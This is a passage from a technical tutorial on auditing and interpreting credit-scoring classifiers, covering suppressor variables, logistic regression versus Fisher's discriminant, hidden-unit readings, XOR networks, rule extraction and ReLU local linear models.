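Spending is thus a suppressor. It has the same average in both classes, yet its weight is nearly as large as the balance's and greatly affects individual borrowers' default probabilities. A borrower with a balance of 1 has a default probability of 0.80 if their spending is average and 0.30 if it is 1.

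### When the two fits disagree

An auditor who runs a logistic regression on a large sample of these borrowers should get almost the same weights as the Gaussian fit, and should investigate any large difference. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, however the inputs are distributed, whereas the Gaussian fit uses only the size, mean and covariance of each class. If the two agree, it's unlikely that a few odd cases or a software setting, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, produced the unit's weights.

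Outliers are one possible reason. Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, showed that ordinary regression, with a number for each class as the target, gives the same direction as the discriminant. The Fisher direction therefore shares the weakness of the least-squares shortcut, which penalises cases that are correct by a wide margin. Suppose we have 100 repayers and 100 defaulters whose means and covariances match the worked example exactly, and we add five defaulters with a balance of 6 and spending of −4. The original unit already gives all five a default probability of almost exactly 1, so they barely affect a logistic regression, but they change the ratio of the spending weight to the balance weight in the Gaussian fit from −0.80 to −0.40. An auditor who sees a gap like this should check the extreme records first, since they may be typing errors.

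The inputs may also not be Gaussian. Suppose the number of late payments follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with a mean of 1 among repayers and 3 among defaulters, and the classes are equally common. The exact log-odds of default are 1.10 × (late payments) − 2, so a sigmoid unit can represent them exactly even though defaulters' counts vary more. The Gaussian fit, using the average variance of 2, gives a weight of 1 and a bias of −2. For a borrower with two late payments, the exact probability of default is 0.55, while the Gaussian fit gives 0.50. *Linear Models for Classification* shows that the log-odds are also linear for a wider family of distributions, and for yes-or-no inputs that are independent within each class. In such cases the auditor should trust the logistic regression.

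Unequal spread between the two classes is more serious when the inputs are roughly Gaussian, because the true boundary then curves and both methods fit a flat one. Lee and Wang point out in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that the boundary a linear method settles on then depends on the method, so more data won't necessarily make the two agree. The auditor can compare the two classes' covariance matrices, and can also add the squares and products of the inputs to the logistic regression to see whether it predicts new cases better.

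If the gap comes from too little data, it should shrink as the sample grows. The Gaussian fit must estimate 76 numbers with 10 inputs and 5,251 with 100, while logistic regression estimates only 11 and 101. If there are more inputs than borrowers, S has no inverse, and the Gaussian fit fails without an extra constraint.

Random variation will always produce some difference, and Fisher's 1938 paper includes a test for whether it is too large to be chance. The auditor takes the unit's weights as a proposal, computes the best discriminant from a fresh sample, and finds the correlation r between the two scores within the classes. With N₁ and N₀ borrowers in the classes, p inputs and n = N₁ + N₀ − 2, the test statistic is

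F = T²(1 − r²)(n − p + 1) / (n(p − 1)), where T² = N₁N₀/(N₁ + N₀) × dᵀS⁻¹d.

The auditor compares the test statistic with the standard F table for p − 1 and n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the proposed weights were fixed in advance, so the sample must be fresh. It also assumes Gaussian inputs.

For 100 borrowers in each class with the worked example's means and covariances, T² is 139, and a proposal passes at the 5% level if r is at least 0.986. Its spending weight must therefore be between −0.70 and −0.90 times its balance weight. A unit that ignored spending would fail, with an r of only 0.6. The threshold was higher in Fisher's own example, with 50 plants from each of two iris species, where a proposed discriminant had to correlate at about 0.998 with the best one to pass at the 1% level.

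### How much data each fit needs

If the inputs are Gaussian with equal covariances, the Gaussian fit makes better use of the data than logistic regression. Bradley Efron calculated how much better in 1975, and Lee and Wang restate and extend his analysis. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the ideal boundary as the sample size n grows, and their extra error relative to that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The relative efficiency of logistic regression is the Gaussian fit's expected extra error divided by logistic regression's, in the limit of large samples. At an efficiency of 0.5, logistic regression needs twice as many cases as the Gaussian fit to get equally close to the ideal.

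The efficiency depends on how far apart the classes are. Efron measured this by Δ = √(dᵀS⁻¹d), the distance between the class means in standard deviations of the best score. For two equally common classes the figures are:

| Separation Δ | Error of the ideal boundary | Efficiency of logistic regression | Cases it needs for every 100 in the Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 101 |
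| 1.5 | 22.7% | 0.968 | 103 |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 111 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.786 | 127 |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 156 |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.486 | 206 |
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 292 |

In the card example Δ is 1.67, so logistic regression loses less than a tenth of the information in the data. The loss grows with the separation because a case far from the boundary has almost no influence on a logistic regression but still helps estimate the means and covariances in the Gaussian fit. When the sample is perfectly separable, logistic regression has no finite weights, but the Gaussian fit usually does.

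Unequal classes can lower the efficiency further. When 90% of cases belong to one class and Δ is 3, the efficiency is 0.667 with one input and falls towards 0.511 as the number of inputs grows.

These ratios make the difference in error look larger than it is. With five inputs, 100 cases, equal classes and a separation of 3, Lee and Wang's large-sample formula gives about 0.7 percentage points of extra error for the Gaussian fit and 1.1 for logistic regression. McLachlan and Byth (1979) also compared expected error rates and found that logistic regression did not fall far short even for widely separated classes. For an auditor, the loss of efficiency may matter more when testing a weight than when classifying borrowers. Ruizvelasco (1991), in *Asymptotic efficiency of logistic-regression relative to linear discriminant-analysis*, calculated that the same efficiency applies to hypothesis tests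 on the weights, however many inputs there are. At a separation of 3, logistic regression therefore needs about 50% more cases than the Gaussian fit to show that a weight differs from zero.

The Gaussian fit's advantage depends on assumptions that loan data rarely satisfy, so it seems safer to fit the unit with logistic regression and use the Gaussian fit as the check.

### Filters and patterns

In the card example both methods give the right weights, but someone could still misread the weight of −2.22 on spending as evidence that defaulters spend less, which they don't.

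Neuroscientists have run into this problem when they train a linear classifier on brain recordings to detect, for example, whether someone is imagining moving the left or the right hand, and then read its weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. They describe the weights as a filter, which combines the inputs to extract a signal. The filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight may do either or both. The pattern is a separate list of numbers that measure how strongly the signal appears in each input.

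Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern follows from the filter. For a single score, it is proportional to the covariance matrix times the weights, or equivalently to each input's covariance with the score. In the card example the two entries are

balance: 1 × 2.78 + 0.8 × (−2.22) = 1,

spending: 0.8 × 2.78 + 1 × (−2.22) = 0.

The pattern is (1,0), which is correct because only the balance differs between the classes. This calculation uses the within-class covariance. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data, which here gives a multiple of the same pattern. When the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the filter and pattern are proportional, so the auditor can read the weights directly.

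A suppressor can have a positive weight. In one of their examples, the class means differ only in the first input, yet the best weight on the second input is twice as large as the weight on the first. The first input alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second has 0.04, but the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92.

Their simulation tested the method on 64 inputs arranged in a grid. In each of 100 datasets, 10% of the data was signal, 60% came from a distractor that overlapped with the signal in one corner, and 30% was noise. They compared the weights of logistic regressions with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on its type. After the conversion, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. All the filters had large weights in a corner that contained no signal, and these weights were so stable across datasets that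 they would have passed a significance test. An auditor therefore can't rule out a suppressor by showing that its weight differs reliably from zero. A penalty that sets many weights to zero doesn't solve this either, since a filter with few non-zero weights may extract a signal that is present in many inputs.

### Can anyone read a linear model?

This group has since extended the warning to explanations of more complex models. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) argue that an explanation should highlight only inputs statistically related to the outcome. Popular methods such as LIME fit a small linear model around one case and report its weights, so they can highlight suppressors too. Gjølbye and colleagues instead convert those weights into a local pattern. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that accuracy may not reveal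 that a model uses a suppressor. Image models that had learned to cancel the effect of a watermark performed just as well on images without one.

It is less clear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. In semi-simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, some cases produced no false positives, and in most cases inputs without signal were unlikely to get a high weight. An auditor can check whether suppressors are a problem for a particular unit by comparing its weights with its pattern, which takes one matrix multiplication.

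The pattern has limits too. For a unit with exactly Fisher's weights, the pattern is Sw = SS⁻¹d = d, the difference between the class averages, which the auditor could have computed without seeing the unit. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, each input's covariance with the class label recovered the true pattern as well as the converted weights did. The pattern can also mislead someone who wants to know which inputs a unit uses. Suppose the lender's unit ignored spending and had weights of (1, 0). Its pattern would be (1, 0.8) because spending is correlated with the balance, even though changing a borrower's spending would not affect the output. Haufe and colleagues warn that when a model extracts the signal poorly, the leftover noise appears in the pattern. They advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

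Gjølbye and colleagues calculate their pattern from the model's output instead of the true label, because a pattern calculated from the label would explain the task and not the model. But a pattern that gives spending a zero still omits spending's effect on the unit's output. Raising the recorded spending by one standard deviation divides the unit's predicted odds of default by about nine, which an auditor needs to know to predict its decisions.

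Unless the inputs are uncorrelated, an auditor therefore needs their covariance as well as the weights to tell what the boundary separates. This matters most when the lender uses the weights to advise people. A refused borrower with a balance of 1 and average spending could lower the unit's estimate from 0.80 to 0.30 by spending more without raising the balance. There is no reason to think this would make the borrower more likely to repay, and *Feature salience* warns that explanations that highlight suppressors lead to this kind of advice.

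## Reading the units of one hidden layer

Suppose the lender takes the unit audited earlier, with z = −1 + 0.7 × (late payments) − 0.2 × (years of credit history), and puts it in a hidden layer with a few other units. A new output unit combines their outputs into a probability of default. Much of the earlier audit still applies to the unit. Its inputs have the same meanings, its boundary at 0.5 is the same line, and each late payment still adds 0.7 to its pre-activation.

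For a borrower with three late payments and four years of history, the unit's output is still 0.574, but it no longer estimates the probability of default or of anything else in the lender's records. The pre-activation has the form of log-odds, and each late payment multiplies the corresponding odds by 2.01, but these are not the odds of any event in the data.

Several of the auditor's checks don't work on a hidden unit because it has no label of its own. The output unit's predicted probabilities must still add up to the number of defaulters, but no comparable rule holds for a hidden unit. An auditor can compute the Fisher direction for default, but a hidden unit whose weights point elsewhere isn't faulty, because training never required that unit to separate defaulters from repayers by itself. The pattern, which shows how strongly each input varies with the unit's score, still works because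 it needs no labels.

The threshold of 0.5 also loses its special status, since the output unit uses the hidden unit's exact value. If v is the weight that the output unit puts on a hidden unit with output h, then a small increase in an input with weight w changes the network's log-odds through this unit at the rate

v × h(1 − h) × w.

With v = 4, the unit's contribution to the network's log-odds changes by 0.7 per late payment at the line where h is 0.5, but by only 0.13 where h is 0.95. An input's total effect on the log-odds is the sum of such terms over all hidden units, so it varies from borrower to borrower.

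### Hidden units that are probabilities

Sigmoid belief networks are an exception. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, defined them as networks whose units are binary random variables. Each unit is on with probability σ(z), where z is the weighted sum of the states of the units that feed into it, plus a bias. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, point out that one can view these weights as the parameters of a logistic regression. A hidden unit's pre-activation, z, is then the log-odds that the unit is on, given the states of the units that feed into it.

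Neal acknowledges that the event may still mean nothing to a person. His experiments had mixed results. In one, he invented four diseases that cause ten symptoms, generated 200 patients, and trained a network with five hidden units on the symptoms alone. This was a related kind of belief network, in which each disease can bring on a symptom independently. The learned weights were close to the true ones, and the fifth unit was largely unused. On another problem whose structure he also knew, the learned weights only vaguely resembled those a person would have chosen by hand.

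An ordinary sigmoid network uses the same formula at each unit as a belief network with the same weights, but its outputs are not the belief network's probabilities. Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, trace the difference to what each unit passes on. A unit in the belief network passes on a state, 0 or 1, while a unit in the ordinary network passes on its probability of being on. Suppose a hidden unit has a probability of 0.5 of being on, and the output unit has a weight of 8 on that unit and a bias of −2. The ordinary network computes σ(8 × 0.5 − 2), or 0.88. In the belief network, the output unit's probability is σ(6) half the time and σ(−2) the other half, which averages 0.56.

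Li and colleagues show that the ordinary network's values are exact for a different model, in which many independent copies replace each hidden unit and share its outgoing weight equally. As the number of copies grows, their average approaches the probability. This gives every hidden unit in an ordinary network a precise statistical meaning, but the lender's records still have no column for it. Belief networks also need more computation. Saul and colleagues explain that exact calculation requires summing over every combination of hidden states, and 30 hidden units have more than a billion combinations.

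### One stretch of boundary per unit

An auditor can also ask what a hidden unit contributes to the network's boundary, without needing a label for the unit. In *Opening the black box*, Kemp, MacAulay and Palcic (1997) argued that people can understand a network's inner workings in much the same way as they understand a linear discriminant. Their cancer research centre was interested in using such classifiers to sort cells, but they tested the idea on artificial data with two inputs so that they could draw the result.

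The data came from two ring-shaped regions that overlap slightly, one for each class. Kemp and colleagues drew 100 training points and 500 test points from each, then compared a linear discriminant, a quadratic one (which adds the squares and product of the inputs), and two networks:

| Classifier | Adjustable numbers | Correct on training points | Correct on test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 3 | 81.5% | 83.7% |
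| Quadratic discriminant | 6 | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 9 | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| Network with 5 hidden units | 21 | 92.5% | 86.0% |

The network with two hidden units had a bent boundary. When the researchers drew each hidden unit's own line on the same plot, one line accounted for the upper left of the boundary and the other for the lower right. Each unit acted as a discriminant for the points in its part of the plot.

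Far from the second unit's line, its output h₂ is almost constant at 0 or 1. The output unit's pre-activation is then v₁h₁ plus a constant, which crosses the threshold at a single value of h₁. The network's boundary there must therefore run parallel to the first unit's line. It lies on that line only if the crossing value is 0.5. If the value is 0.9, the boundary is shifted by 2.2/‖w‖ toward larger h₁. Near the point where the two units' lines meet, both outputs change, so the boundary's corner is rounded.

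Large weights shrink both the gap and the rounding. Laveglia and Trentin (2023) describe the same effect in *Downward-Growing Neural Networks*: when the weights are large, a unit's output is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs, and the network's boundary is approximately a chain of straight segments taken from the first layer.

The network with five hidden units had the boundary that was easiest to read, with five straight segments and almost no rounding. Kemp and colleagues trained it for 10,000 iterations instead of 200, which made its weights large. It did best on the training points but worse than the two-unit network on the test points, which they attributed to overfitting. The three nonlinear classifiers were trained on a single training set and scored within about two percentage points of each other on 1,000 test points, so their order could be partly chance. Still, the conditions that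 made the segments easy to see also led the network to fit individual training points.

The example supports a limited version of the argument. An auditor can find a hidden unit's line from the weights into that unit, but needs the output weights and the values of the other units to learn which part of the line, if any, belongs to the network's boundary. A plot shows this at a glance for two inputs, but no such plot exists for 50.

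### XOR with numbers

XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, shows how much a unit can depend on the others. This network computes it with two hidden sigmoid units:

h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10),

h₂ = σ(−20x₁ − 20x₂ + 30),

y = σ(20h₁ + 20h₂ − 30).

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Log-odds of y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.00005 | 1.00000 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.99995 |
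| 1, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00000 | 0.00005 | −10 | 0.00005 |

The first hidden unit is on when at least one input is 1 (OR), and the second is on unless both inputs are 1 (NAND). The output unit is on when both hidden units are on (AND). The hidden units' boundaries are the parallel lines x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and the network's output is high between them.

The effect of x₁ on the output, however, has no single size or even direction. When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 20 to the log-odds of y. When x₂ is 1, the same change subtracts 20. For values in between, the slope of the log-odds with respect to x₁ is

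400 × [h₁(1 − h₁) − h₂(1 − h₂)],

which is 100 on the first line, zero midway between the lines and −100 on the second. Any single coefficient for x₁ would have to average these. A logistic regression fitted to the four cases does so and gives both inputs a weight of zero and every case a probability of 0.5. Fisher's method fails too, because both classes have the same average input, (0.5, 0.5), so there is no difference between the means to work with.

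An auditor could make the single unit work by adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input. The formula z = −10 + 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 40x₁x₂ gives the right log-odds in all four cases, and its last term shows that each input reverses the other's effect. This works for any function of yes-or-no inputs, but the full formula has a coefficient for every combination of inputs, which means 1,024 coefficients for 10 inputs and over a billion for 30.

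### A unit's role depends on its partners

Other pairs of hidden units compute XOR equally well. For example:

h₁ = σ(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10),

h₂ = σ(−20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10),

y = σ(20h₁ + 20h₂ − 10).

Here the first unit is on when only x₁ is 1, the second is on when only x₂ is 1, and the output unit is on when either of those units is on.

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) uses these two solutions to argue that we can't always explain a system's parts from what the whole does. A single unit can compute eight on-or-off functions that depend on both inputs, and either hidden unit in an XOR network can compute any of the eight. So we can't narrow down which of them the first hidden unit computes just by knowing that the network computes XOR. But once we know that the first unit computes OR, the second must compute NAND or its opposite,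 AND. If it computed any other of the eight functions, the hidden layer would give the same outputs for two input pairs with different XOR values.

The two networks also differ away from the four training cases. At (0.5, 0.5), the first network outputs almost 1 and the second almost 0. They agree on only half the area of the square between the four cases. An auditor who checked both networks against the training data would find no errors, and would have to look at the hidden units to see that they give different outputs for new inputs.

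The solution a network reaches depends on its starting weights. If both hidden units began with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and stay copies of each other, so training starts from small random weights. According to Watson, if one unit then drifts slightly towards OR, the training error pushes the other towards NAND, and if the first drifts towards "only x₁", the other moves towards "only x₂".

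### What the function says about the weights

Some changes to the weights leave the function exactly as it was. One is to reorder the hidden units, taking their outgoing weights along. Another is to flip a unit's sign. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse all the weights into a tanh unit, its bias and its outgoing weights, and the two reversals cancel. For the logistic function, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so we also have to add the old outgoing weight to the output unit's bias. Flipping h₂ in the first XOR network turns NAND into AND and gives

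h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30),

y = σ(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10).

The output is the same for every input, but the description has changed from "at least one, and not both" to "at least one, minus the case of both". Two hidden units allow 8 versions of this kind, and ten allow about 3.7 billion. Anyone comparing the weights from two training runs has to match up the units and their signs first.

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output, these are the only such changes, provided that no unit is redundant. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues restate the three conditions for this in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (2026). A hidden unit's incoming weights can't all be zero, because its output would then be constant. Its outgoing weights can't all be zero either. No two hidden units can have the same incoming weights and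 bias, or exactly opposite ones, because one unit could then replace both. If two networks meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only in the units' order and signs. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) extends the conditions for redundancy to several outputs.

The proof by Bioli and colleagues subtracts one network's formula from the other's. Because the networks compute the same function, the resulting weighted sum of tanh functions and a constant equals zero for every input. They show that tanh functions whose incoming weights and biases differ by more than an overall sign are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The total can therefore be zero only if each unit in one network cancels against a matching unit in the other. The two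 functions need to agree only on a region of inputs, however small, and the result also holds for logistic units.

Similar results hold for deeper networks. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves that two many-layered tanh networks with the same output are the same up to these symmetries, if their weights and biases avoid certain special values, such as zero biases and simple ratios between weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, read the earlier literature as suggesting that the function a network computes generally determines its architecture, weights and biases, apart from symmetries and special cases.

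Sussmann's theorem does not restore the last of the five conditions for readability, that the data largely fix the weights, because it assumes that we know the function throughout a region, and training supplies only a finite set of examples. Both XOR networks meet Sussmann's conditions, but they compute different functions that agree on the four training cases.

Knowing the function approximately may not be enough either. Bioli and colleagues note that networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different weights. For example, two units with almost the same incoming weights can have huge outgoing weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. But they also prove that the weights can't grow without limit if a series of networks approaches one that has the same number of hidden units and no redundant ones.

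### Turning units into rules

Another way to read a hidden layer is to turn each unit into a logical rule and combine the rules. In the first XOR network the rules are "h₁ if x₁ or x₂", "h₂ unless both x₁ and x₂" and "y if h₁ and h₂". Substituting the first two into the third gives "y if exactly one of x₁ and x₂".

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) turns this into a practical method. It assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so each link contributes either its whole weight or nothing. A unit's rule then only has to list the combinations of active links whose total weight is enough to turn the unit on.

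For a sigmoid unit, the assumption holds to within 0.05 when the pre-activation is above 3 or below −3. The XOR network satisfies it easily when each input is 0 or 1. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, at least one hidden unit has an output between 0.05 and 0.95 over 30% of the input square. With weights and biases a tenth as large, h₁ would range only from 0.27 to 0.95, and calling it "on" or "off" would discard most of the information it passes on. Towell and Shavlik point out that a steeper sigmoid makes the assumption safer, and their method uses a steeper sigmoid at a late stage.

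The obvious way to find a unit's rules is to test every subset of its incoming links. The number of subsets doubles with each extra link, so 20 links have about a million. This search can also produce many rules that hide a simple pattern. In one example, four rules together amount to "A if at least three of B, C, D and not-E".

Towell and Shavlik therefore search directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions", in six steps:

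1. Group a unit's incoming links by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that never affect whether the unit is on.
4. Retrain the biases, with the weights fixed, to make up for these changes.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule where possible.

In their illustration, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. Any two of the heavier links turn it on, but one alone doesn't, even if all four lighter links are active too. The method therefore drops the lighter links, which leaves the rule "two of these three". A harder unit turns on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules: any two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all of the second.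 The computation the method needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit.

They tested the new method on two problems from molecular biology, recognising promoters (short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) and finding splice junctions (points where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences). The method reduced the promoter network, which had about 3,000 links, to nine rules, while searching subsets gave 322 rules on average. The new method's rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks.

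On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But where the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. Someone reading the rules to find a network's mistakes would therefore miss most of them. Towell and Shavlik attribute such differences mainly to the many weak links that the rules leave out, whose small effects can add up.

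The hidden units in these networks also had names from the start. The researchers translated biologists' rules into a network, giving each hidden unit a concept such as "minus 10 region", and then trained it. The extracted rules could reuse the names only if training had not changed what the units responded to. Towell and Shavlik found the meanings usually quite stable, but warned that large shifts could make the rules hard to understand, and that the method required networks built in this way. Later designs that train hidden units on labels of their own share the advantage of named units. Without names, the results were less manageable. They report that Saito and Nakano, who wrote rules directly from inputs to outputs, got over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs, even with a limit of four conditions per rule.

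More recent work has asked whether a network's units can be read as logic gates in only one way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible subnetwork, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of the 85, they listed every assignment of logic gates to its units that matched the units' outputs. They found an average of 536 assignments per subnetwork, more than 45,000 in total.

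Part of the reason is that their procedure doesn't require outputs near 0 or 1, so any gap between a unit's outputs can separate "off" from "on". Suppose we reduce the weights into h₁ in the first XOR network to 4 and its bias to −2. Its output is then 0.12 when neither input is 1, 0.88 when one is and 0.998 when both are. The unit computes OR if we put the cut between 0.12 and 0.88, and AND if we put it between 0.88 and 0.998. If we make matching changes to h₂, the network still computes XOR, but we can read h₁ as AND and h₂ as "neither", with the output unit on when both are off. Such alternative readings are less likely when units are nearly always fully on or off, which is another reason to check that assumption before extracting rules.

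Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many readings may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control what a network does. An auditor who wants to report how the network reached a decision has a harder problem, because the readings describe different intermediate steps. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, but larger networks had more. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and none of the trained networks had exactly one reading.

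## Following boundaries through several layers

So far every hidden unit has taken the lender's records as its inputs. A unit in a second hidden layer takes the outputs of the first-layer units instead. Its boundary is still flat, but only when plotted against those outputs. To find where it lies in terms of late payments and years of history, an auditor has to trace it back through the first layer. Plotted against those original inputs, the boundary is curved or bent.

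### From flat to bent

Take two inputs, two first-layer units h₁ = σ(x₁) and h₂ = σ(x₂), and a second-layer unit with the pre-activation

z = 10h₁ + 10h₂ − 15.

The unit's boundary is the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5 when plotted against h₁ and h₂, but a curve when plotted against the inputs. The curve passes through (1.10, 1.10), where both first-layer outputs equal 0.75. As x₁ grows, h₁ approaches 1 and the value of h₂ on the boundary falls towards 0.5, so the curve approaches the line x₂ = 0 without reaching it. The two inputs affect the unit equally at (1.10, 1.10), but at (3, 0.19) a small change in x₂ has more than five times the effect of the same change in x₁.

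With ReLUs in the first layer, the curve becomes a chain of straight pieces. Let z = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. Where both inputs are positive, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, its ReLU returns 0, so the boundary is x₁ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, the boundary is x₂ = 1. The boundary bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it crosses the boundaries of the first-layer units. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that at any depth, except for rare combinations of weights, a ReLU unit's boundary is a "bent hyperplane" that can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

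### One logistic regression per region

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which ReLU units are on, with a positive pre-activation, and which are off. For a given pattern, we can write each layer's ReLUs as a mask, a matrix D with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The first layer's output is then D₁(W₁x + b₁). With two hidden layers, output weights v and output bias c, the network's final pre-activation is

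z = vD₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + c,

which multiplies out to

z = (vD₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (vD₂W₂D₁b₁ + vD₂b₂ + c).

The first bracket is a single list of weights and the second is a single number. If the output unit is a sigmoid, the whole network is therefore a logistic regression for all inputs with this pattern. The layers collapse as purely linear layers do, but with masks between the matrices. The formula is called a local linear model, and its weights have exact odds ratios, as in any logistic regression.

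Once the lower masks are fixed, each unit's pre-activation is a linear function of x, so the condition for a unit to be on is one linear inequality. The formula applies exactly to the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities. These inputs form a region with flat sides, and a straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two first-layer units:

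A = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/√2),

B = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2).

The four ReLU units in the second layer have these pre-activations:

- unit 1: A + B/4 − 0.3
- unit 2: A/2 + B/3 − 0.3
- unit 3: A/3 + B/2 − 0.3
- unit 4: A/4 + B − 0.3

The boundaries of A and B are the two diagonals, which divide the square of inputs into quarters. In the bottom quarter A and B are both off, so all four second-layer units are off too, and the quarter is one region. In the left quarter only A is on. Units 1 to 4 turn on when A passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and these thresholds form four parallel lines that cut the quarter into five strips. The right quarter mirrors the left and has five more strips. In the top quarter both A and B are on, and the four second-layer boundaries are slanted lines that all cross one another. Four lines with six crossings make 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions, so the network has 1 + 5 + 5 + 11 = 22 regions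 in total.

Six units have 64 conceivable patterns, so most of them never occur. For example, units 3 and 4 can't be on in the left quarter while units 1 and 2 are off. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) gives a simple upper bound on the number of regions, the product of the most regions each layer could make by itself, which here is 4 × 11 = 44. The true maximum for these layer sizes is 22. The bound is too high partly because, where only one first-layer unit is on, the second layer receives a single varying number, and four units can cut a line into at most five parts.

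To turn this into a classifier, let's add a sigmoid output unit with a weight of 1 on each second-layer unit and a bias of −0.15. Its boundary at 0.5 runs through five of the regions:

| Quarter | Second-layer units on | Log-odds in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ − 0.45 |
| Top | 1 | −0.53x₁ + 0.88x₂ − 0.45 |
| Top | 1 and 4 | 1.77x₂ − 0.75 |
| Top | 4 | 0.53x₁ + 0.88x₂ − 0.45 |
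| Right | 4 | 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ − 0.45 |

From left to right, the boundary rises, levels off at x₂ = 0.42, then falls. An auditor can read each row like any other logistic regression. But increasing x₁ lowers the log-odds on the left, doesn't change them in the middle, and raises them on the right, so x₁ has no single effect across the whole network.

### Unwrapping a trained network

A network with 160 hidden units has 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns, far too many to list, so Sudjianto and colleagues look only for those that the training cases produce. They run every training case through the network, group the cases that share a pattern, and multiply out the matrices and masks for each group to get its local model, a process they call unwrapping. For each local model, their software reports the number of cases in the region, the mix of outcomes, and the model's AUC inside its region and on all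 the training data.

One of their tests used data on home-equity credit lines, which FICO published for a 2018 challenge in explainable machine learning. After preprocessing, the data had 9,871 applicants and 35 inputs. The researchers trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on 80% of the applicants, about 7,900, and unwrapped it into 7,423 local models, one for each region. At least 6,900 regions must therefore have held exactly one applicant. In 98.2% of the regions, all the applicants had the same outcome.

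Each of these formulas exactly reproduces the network's output for its applicant and gives the exact effect of any change that stays inside the region. But it's nearly worthless as evidence about borrowers, because a region with one applicant has only one recorded outcome for estimating 35 weights and a bias. A logistic regression fitted to that region alone would have no finite solution, for the same reason that one fitted to perfectly separable data has none. The weights aren't arbitrary, because the other applicants helped to train the network that produced them. But the data in the region can't confirm that one more late payment raises the risk by the stated amount, or raises it at all.

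The regions are probably also too small for the weights to help much in predicting the network's own behaviour. Late payments are counted in whole numbers, and one more may move the applicant into a region with a different formula. "Each late payment doubles the odds" could therefore be exactly true within the applicant's current region and still give the wrong odds after the next late payment.

Comparing a model's performance inside and outside its region gives some idea of what the network has learned. Sudjianto and colleagues also trained a network on artificial data in which the classes formed two noisy concentric circles. The model from the largest region had an AUC of 0.74 on its own 62 cases but 0.50, the same as guessing, on all the cases. This is expected, because each local model there supplies one short stretch of a round boundary. On the credit data, many models from the largest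 regions did better on all applicants than on those in their own region, and their weights were similar. The network seems to have learned something close to one logistic regression, split into thousands of slightly different copies.

### Merging the regions

Sudjianto and colleagues regard most of the tiny regions as redundant and merge them:

1. Start with each local model as its own cluster.
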